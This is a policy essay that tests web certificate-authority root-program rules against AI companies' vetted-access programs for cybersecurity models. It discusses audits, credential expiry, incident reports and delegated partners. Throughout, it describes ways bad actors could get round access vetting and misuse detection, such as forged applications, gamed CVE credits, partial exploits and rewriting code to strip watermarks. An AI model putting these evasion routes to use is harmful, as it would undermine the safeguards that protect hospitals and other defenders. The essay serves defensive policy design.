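Stamos and Saxe think restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. Stamos thinks the important change came in 2025, when ordinary commercial models became better than most human experts at finding bugs. He would use written rules to regulate only the ability to produce complete working exploits, and otherwise get the models to more American defenders. Such rules would be easier to enforce fairly than a ban on finding flaws, because any model that writes secure code has to recognize insecure code. But an attacker could stop just short of a complete exploit and finish it elsewhere, as they could under a duty to report.

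Saxe wants access for engineers at thousands of organizations, open-source enthusiasts and graduate students, because nobody can predict who will invent the best defensive systems. He notes that people raised similar fears about earlier dual-use tools, including Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits, and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. He thinks both helped defenders more than attackers. Fuzzing is the closer precedent because it finds unknown flaws, while Metasploit mostly packages known ones. But with fuzzing, people still had to do the difficult work of turning a crash into an attack, and the new models can do much of that work. Saxe says he would support restricting a frontier model if the evidence changed.

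Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone and no regulator could have stopped it. The article argues that Anthropic's choice not to was reasonable, but the next company's choice might not be. It proposes that a public body test models before release and have the power to pause a deployment that crosses lines set in advance. In the United States, this could be the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency. The article cites California's SB 53 as an example of such a line. That law uses a threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but only requires companies to report on their safeguards.

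The June directive doesn't refute that proposal, since it was issued after release and without a published threshold. Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Stamos also wants written rules, though he doubts that regulating the core models will achieve much while open-weight ones are available. A power to pause releases would leave most of the vetting problem unsolved. A regulator could decide whether anyone should get a model, but somebody would still have to decide whether to give a particular penetration tester access.

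The Stimson Center distrusts both kinds of gatekeeper. It argues that export controls and limited releases concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies, and that officials can use safety measures to discipline companies they dislike. It grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. But it expects an openly available equivalent within a year, and would rather spend the time and money on faster patching and stronger systems. The administration, however, proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

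Stimson's approach has an advantage for the people the fourth premise is about. A hospital that patches its servers quickly is safer whether the attacker is an approved customer, a thief with a stolen account or someone running an open-weight model. Its safety also depends less on a gatekeeper's motives. But many hospitals can't patch that quickly, and until they can, somebody still has to decide who gets the strongest models first.

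## Root program rules tested on AI access

While hospitals catch up on patching, AI companies will keep choosing who gets the strongest models. They could borrow some of the rules root programs use to choose CAs. Each rule worked on the web because of a particular fact about certificates or CAs. Copying a rule where that fact doesn't hold could make an access program look safer than it is.

### Published criteria and reasons

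Mozilla publishes the requirements for joining its trusted list and changes them only after consulting the public. CAs apply through the Common CA Database, which several root programs share. The programs follow a common policy there and may add stricter rules (CCADB, 2026).

A CA must also publish its practices in enough detail for a competent reader to check them. From July 2027 it may no longer promise to do something "promptly" or "periodically" if it could reasonably name a deadline. According to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*, this is because trust depends on auditors and the wider community understanding how a CA works.

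Mozilla decides on applications through a public process, but says it is "under no obligation to explain the reasoning behind any inclusion decision." A CA that objects can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Mozilla announces when it removes a CA for breaking the rules. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) also leaves a lot to judgment, because Chrome weighs a CA's value to its users against the risk of continuing to trust it. The public record is the main check on this discretion, since anyone can read the CA's audit statements and incident reports and judge whether the decision was sensible.

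Publishing criteria is harmless when meeting them makes the applicant safer. Mozilla requires CAs to protect the accounts that can issue certificates with a second login factor or equivalent controls. A CA that adopts this only to get onto the list is still harder to break into, and so is an applicant that follows an AI company's account security rules only to get access. But if the published criteria include a year-old company and a client reference, criminals can read them and know what to buy or forge.

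Anthropic publishes its criteria anyway, and in some detail. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one of four proofs in its own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities
- full membership in FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability with a CVE number
- a recognized testing accreditation

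A smaller firm with none of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The one-year rule would have excluded the youngest companies that the certificate vendors used, at least until the vendors began registering companies in advance. The CVE credit looks easier to get around. A dishonest firm could find one modest flaw with a public model, report it properly and collect the credit. The credit would prove that the firm can find flaws and has reported one, but not that it would report the next 60.

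OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. It bases approval on identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." It also says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access, which is reassuring because applicants may be its customers. But a small testing firm can't tell from these criteria whether it qualifies. Mozilla would probably ask a CA to revise a document that described its practices in such general terms.

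Both companies could adopt more of Mozilla's practice without helping forgers much. They could state the minimum evidence for each tier, announce changes in advance, and tell refused applicants which broad requirement they failed, such as identity, account security or authority to test. They could still keep their fraud checks secret. Anthropic already lets refused applicants try again after seven days with stronger evidence, and this second chance is far more useful to applicants who know what was weak the first time. Knowing that would also help forgers, so the company would have to link repeat applications and review them together.

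Publishing the reasons for each approval would be less useful for AI access than it is for CAs. Readers can check Mozilla's decision on a CA against the CA's public record, but most of a tester's record is confidential. An AI company could give persuasive reasons for approving a firm, and nobody outside could tell whether they were true.

### Independent audits

Auditors can see records the public can't. Mozilla requires a CA to have an independent audit before it joins and at least once a year afterward. The audits must cover each root key without gaps, from the day the CA generates it until Mozilla stops trusting it. If Mozilla doubts an audit, it can demand another at the CA's expense, from a different auditor if necessary.

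Regular audits give root programs information about CAs they couldn't inspect themselves. They also force CAs to keep records that can be examined when something goes wrong. But the CA DigiNotar had passed its audits before the 2011 break-in.

The security company Fox-IT investigated that attack and published its full findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruders got into DigiNotar's network on June 17 and eventually controlled all eight servers that ran its CAs. They issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but didn't tell the browser makers or the public. It missed a certificate for Google's domains that somebody used to intercept connections, mostly in Iran. Browsers that received this certificate checked with DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid, and Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses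 in those queries.

Fox-IT's interim report of September 2011 described ordinary weaknesses: outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers Fox-IT examined, and a weak administrator password. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single stolen login gave access to all of them. The discovery came from a Chrome user in Iran, not from the auditors. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites could use, and it displayed a warning that the user asked about on a Google help forum in late August.

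Ryan Hurst, who consulted for DigiNotar in the 1990s, recalls on Unmitigated Risk that the data center that housed its CA still had concrete anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War. He uses the story to argue that CAs have put great effort into physical security, while most attacks that matter come over the network. He adds that annual audits examine a past period, and that a CA's systems may change thousands of times between audits.

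For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla requires CAs that issue website certificates to obtain a detailed report on their controls, including what the auditor tested, how, when and with what result. The CA must give Mozilla this report within 30 days of a request, but doesn't have to publish it. An AI company could use a similar arrangement to show a regulator or an outside reviewer how it vets people without revealing its methods to forgers.

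An auditor of a trusted-access program would have plenty to do:

1. Take a sample of approvals and refusals and check whether staff applied the published criteria. Refusals matter because they could reveal that the company favors big customers or turns away competitors.
2. Compare the list of approved customers with the accounts for which the company's servers have actually relaxed the safeguards. Any account on only one of the lists is an error.
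3. Submit false applications, with invented companies and borrowed credentials, and count how many succeed.
4. Measure how long staff took to respond to misuse alerts, and how long a suspended account kept working.
5. Visit some customers and check the security controls they claim to have.

The false applications would be especially valuable because nobody has published how often AI companies approve bad applicants. But the test has to be fairly large. If an auditor sent 60 false applications and the company caught every one, the true failure rate for fakes of that quality could still be nearly 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A rich attacker might also produce better fakes than the auditor.

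The customer visits would check security controls that the AI companies mostly take on trust. Anthropic asks organizations applying for Red Team Access to attest that they run background checks, manage the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio making the related point that containing an AI agent depends on the controls around it: "enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model." An audit of the AI company alone would miss those controls.

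Audits work best when the danger lies in systems and records the auditor can examine, and when faults are common enough to show up in a sample. A CA that skips a check has probably skipped it many times, but dishonest customers are rare. In the earlier example, five of about 9,457 admitted users were malicious. An auditor who examined 200 of them at random would have only a 10% chance of including any of the five, and might not recognize a malicious user because his paperwork had already satisfied one set of reviewers.

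Hurst proposes making CAs less dependent on audits by running their software on hardware that can prove which program is running. The CA would publish the program so that anybody could check that it matches the one running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple devices, already works roughly like this. A user's device sends work only to servers that can prove they are running a published build. An AI company might be able to use the same technique to prove that its servers relax the safeguards only for listed accounts, which outsiders currently have no good way to check. The technique wouldn't show what the people behind those accounts do with their findings.

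### Expiry and renewal

A certificate's end date limits the harm from mistakes that the CA and the auditor both missed. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates in three steps. CAs will also have to repeat their domain checks more often.

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check | Average time left on a stolen key |
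|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | About 24 days |

The last column assumes that the thief is equally likely to steal the key on any day of a full-length certificate's life, and that revocation doesn't reach the victims. Under these assumptions, the reform cuts the average time he can use the key by nearly 90%. It also helps when a domain changes hands, because the previous owner's certificate stops working sooner.

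Short lifetimes are practical because software can renew a certificate in seconds. Starting March 15, 2027, Chrome will require CAs to support automated issuance and renewal for every type of website certificate they offer, and to prove it by renewing test certificates at least every 30 days. Supporters of a 47-day limit intend it to make replacing certificates by hand very inconvenient, and it will.

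AI companies can shorten the life of login credentials just as easily. Anthropic requires organizations in its program to replace their API keys, the secret codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. In its developer console, the two higher tiers don't allow these keys at all, and Defense Access is due to stop accepting them on December 15, 2026. Anthropic instead recommends a system that automatically issues temporary credentials, which a thief can't use for long.

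Since October 1, OpenAI has required existing individual users to keep a physical security key registered to their account. Users who remove their last qualifying key or turn off the required security settings can lose approval and must verify their identity again. This continuing condition is arguably better than a fixed end date, because access can stop when the risk changes rather than months later.

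Neither company appears to set an end date for the approval itself. Annual renewal would let reviewers check whether the firm still exists, whether its testers still work there and whether its accreditation is current. Renewal should also cover changes of ownership. Under Chrome's rules, CAs should not assume that trust is transferable, and they must give at least 30 days' notice of a sale where the law permits. Without such a rule, a criminal who can't get his own firm approved could buy an approved one, much as the certificate vendors' customers paid extra for a certificate with a reputation.

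Frequent human review takes a lot of staff time, though. A program that reviewed 10,000 grants every three months would carry out 40,000 reviews a year, which would occupy about 22 full-time staff at an hour per review. If each review also wrongly rejected 5% of honest users, independently of earlier reviews, only about 81% of them would still have access after a year. Companies would do better to check account security and business registration automatically every week or so, and have a person review each grant once a year or when something changes.

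Expiry works well for certificates because a thief needs a valid one each time he deceives somebody. He needs a stolen AI account only while he is producing exploits, and he can still use them after the access expires. Even seven days can be long enough to produce them, since OpenAI's smaller run against the hardened Linux kernel took under five.

### Incident reports and the case of Entrust

Root programs also learn about CAs from the mistakes CAs report themselves. Chrome counts any failure to meet its policy as an incident and requires the CA to report it on Mozilla's public bug tracker "regardless of perceived impact." A CA that misses a deadline for fixing the problem must file a second report about the delay.

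Some of these incidents are minor. From June 15, 2026, Chrome required each CA's policy document to state that the CA follows Chrome's rules. Let's Encrypt knew about the change but forgot to add the statement in time. The omission put no users in danger. According to its report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), Let's Encrypt noticed it after a competitor, Google Trust Services, publicly reported a similar failure.

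The questioning can be severe. When the Greek CA HARICA reported an incident that summer, questioners on Mozilla Bugzilla asked which controls had existed beforehand and why they hadn't worked. They warned that they would not accept promises of more training or human review as an answer. They wanted claims backed by evidence others could check, such as old versions of documents and database records.

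Over time, such reports show what usually goes wrong. In *A Complete Study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* (2019), Serrano, Hadan and Camp collected more than 1,300 incidents involving CAs and studied 379 of them in detail. Software bugs caused about a quarter. In nearly a fifth, the CA had misunderstood the rules or believed it was following them. Roughly one in seven came from business decisions or testing, and about one in ten from human error. The study also recorded whether the CA had disclosed each incident itself. A root program learns more from a CA that finds and reports its own mistakes than from one that waits for outsiders to report them.

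Chrome's 2024 decision on Entrust rested on this kind of record. That March, outsiders pointed out that Entrust had issued thousands of certificates without a required link to its statement of practices. The missing link was unlikely to hurt anybody, but Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates for a time and resisted revoking them. The inquiry also turned up other problems and unkept promises from earlier incidents. On June 27, Chrome announced that publicly reported failures over several years formed a pattern and that it had lost confidence in the company. It didn't claim that an attacker had used an Entrust certificate against anyone.

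This worked because small failures showed how the institution would handle a large one, and because every faulty certificate carried Entrust's signature. Entrust could argue about how serious the fault was, but couldn't deny having issued the certificates.

### Who made the exploit?

An exploit carries no such signature, so tracing one to an approved user is much harder. Investigators who recover the code after an attack may recognize the servers or habits of a known group. But comments and coding style are only weak clues to whether a model wrote the code, and the attacker can remove them or have a second model rewrite it. An AI company could put a hidden marker in its model's output, but rewriting would probably destroy the marker too.

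The investigators could send the code to the AI companies and ask them to search their records. This could work if the company kept the conversation, the attacker used the code mostly unchanged, and the investigators asked the right company in time. A search for exact copies would miss a version with a few changed names, so the company would have to search for requests about the same flaw instead.

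That search might produce several suspects. Suppose ten parties knew about the flaw before the attack. Three were approved customers who had all found it with the same model, and seven were outsiders. If all ten were equally likely to be the attacker, there would be a 30% chance that the attacker was one of the three customers, and a 10% chance for each customer individually. The company would have good reason to look closely at all three accounts, but no basis for publicly accusing any of them.

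An AI company with no recorded misuse by its customers deserves less confidence than a CA with a clean record. People can inspect the CA's certificates, so a long period without serious faults is evidence that the CA is reliable. If no attacks have been traced to the AI company's approved defenders, there may have been none, or nobody may have been able to trace them.

Public reports would work much better for the AI companies' own failures. OpenAI, for example, knows what went wrong with its verification process in August. In a report in the root programs' style, it would explain when the fault began, how it discovered the fault, how many accounts were affected, whether anyone had gained access without a proper check, and what would prevent the fault from happening again. OpenAI could withhold details that would help a forger. Anthropic and Google could then check whether their systems had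 the same fault, as Let's Encrypt did.

Companies could also report some customer incidents, without names. Other programs could learn from cases such as a stolen account, a model that attacked the wrong system or a customer that shared its login. These reports would cover only the cases the company noticed, so they would not measure how much misuse there is.

### Penalties that give notice

Root programs can penalize a CA by demanding a repair plan or an extra audit, limiting which of its certificates they accept, or removing it altogether. They often phase a CA out. Chrome, for example, accepts certificates issued before a set date until they expire, and rejects later ones. It uses the timestamp from a public log rather than the date the CA writes in the certificate, so a CA can't evade the penalty by backdating.

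Entrust's customers got more than four months to find another CA. In a smaller case in 2026, the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional had a set of certificates that didn't meet Chrome's rule on dedicating each hierarchy to websites. It decided not to ask for an exemption and, according to Mozilla Bugzilla, accepted a phase-out beginning at the end of September. Notice like this protects honest websites from losing service because of their CA's mistakes.

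An AI company could copy the root programs' range of penalties for ordinary breaches. Anthropic already has an automatic penalty in its developer console. An organization that exceeds a higher tier's user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A firm that reported its findings late might drop to a lower tier, and one with poor account security might have a week to fix it.

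But a long notice period would be a serious mistake if the company suspected that a customer was hoarding exploits. OpenAI's Linux run took ten days, and a dishonest tester given four months' warning could spend all four months adding to his collection. The company would have to suspend him first and investigate afterward. This would sometimes mean suspending an honest tester mid-job, so a quick review by somebody not involved in the original decision would be important.

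### Responsibility for delegates

CAs sometimes let other organizations, called subordinate CAs, issue certificates under their authority. A subordinate CA's mistakes can be as dangerous as those of the CA above it. In 2015 Google discovered that MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, had issued false certificates for several Google domains. MCS Holdings was a subordinate of CNNIC, a Chinese CA. Google and Mozilla withdrew trust from CNNIC, although CNNIC hadn't issued the false certificates itself.

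Chrome now makes each CA responsible for the continued compliance of its subordinates and of any outside parties it delegates work to. A CA must give at least three weeks' notice before creating a subordinate that somebody else will run, and needs Chrome's express approval to proceed. Mozilla requires CAs to disclose new subordinate CAs in the shared database within seven days of creating them, and before they issue anything.

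Chrome enforces this even when the delegation is indirect. In August 2026 it objected to a certificate that SECOM, a Japanese CA, had issued from one of its roots to vouch for another. A separate organization, JPRS, ran subordinate CAs under the second root. According to SECOM's report on Mozilla Bugzilla, Chrome's view was that SECOM had added JPRS's CAs, without permission, to the list of CAs that Chrome trusts. Chrome asked SECOM to complete the missing notification and file a public report.

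AI companies have begun to delegate too. Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only an organization's internal work. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* rules out using it for security services sold to others, which a separate partner program allows. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the companies that will use the models to protect their customers. Partners can build approved capabilities into a product or use them in a service that their own staff run. In either case, only the partner, not its customers, has direct access to the model, as ITPro reported when the program began.

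Anthropic makes similar distinctions but spells out more of them. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the customer receives. In a constrained product, customers can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for anything less restricted. Each service or product needs its own approval and a company officer's signature, and Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

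A constrained product resembles a safeguard that root programs already encourage. A CA can limit a subordinate's certificate to certain domains, and browsers will reject anything the subordinate signs for other domains. The subordinate's mistakes can then affect only the permitted domains, and the CA doesn't have to rely on the subordinate's promises.

The limits on an AI product are looser. A service that scans its customers' code for flaws can't easily verify whose code it has received. An attacker could become a customer, upload a widely used open-source library as part of his own application, and learn about the library's flaws from the report without seeing the model's raw output. The partner could reduce this risk by sending findings in public code only to the maintainers. It would also have to vet its own customers, because even a careful review of the partner by the AI company wouldn't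 protect anyone from those customers.

The AI company also needs to be able to trace a suspicious request to a particular client. If a partner sends all its traffic through one account, an alert will identify only the partner, which may have a thousand clients. Partners could label each request with a code that identifies the client without revealing its name, and keep a record of the matching names in case of an investigation. The company could then tell the partner to cut off one client instead of ending the service for everyone.

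That matters because cutting off a major security vendor could weaken the defenses of hospitals and banks that have never dealt with the AI company. The company might hesitate to do it, as DigiCert hesitated to revoke its faulty certificates. Mozilla has responded to such delays by requiring CAs to prepare plans for mass revocation and to warn customers not to use public certificates on systems that can't replace them in time. An AI company could require partners to show that their products will keep working without its model, even if less well.

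Delegation extends beyond partners with products to sell. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without approval. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. Most of the other details, including who the people were and what they wanted, came from Bloomberg rather than Anthropic. The public evidence doesn't show that they used the model to attack anyone.

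Anthropic had picked Glasswing's members with great care, but screening them more strictly would not have prevented access through a vendor. Chrome's rule on delegated parties would make Anthropic as responsible for its contractors as for its own staff. To apply the rule, an AI company would need a complete list of everyone who can access the model, including cloud providers, evaluators and contractors, and a way to cut off each of them separately. It is well placed to do this because the model runs on servers it controls or has approved.

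| Rule | Condition that made it work for certificates | Does the condition hold for AI access? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria and reasons | Meeting the criteria makes an applicant safer, and outsiders can check the decision | For account security, yes; for intent and confidential work, no | Carries over in part |
| Independent audits | The danger lies in systems and records an auditor can examine | For the company's vetting, yes; for what customers keep, no | Carries over in part |
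| Expiry and renewal | The credential is useless once it expires | For accounts, yes; for past findings, no | Carries over in part |
| Incident reports on the gatekeeper's or issuer's own failures | The responsible organization can explain what happened | Yes | Carries over |
| A clean incident record as proof of good conduct | Outsiders can trace misconduct to its source | Rarely | Misleads |
| Graduated sanctions with notice | Waiting does little harm | Only for minor breaches | Carries over in part |
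| Responsibility for delegates | The gatekeeper knows who the delegates are and can cut them off | Yes, if the company lists them all and partners can identify their clients | Carries over |
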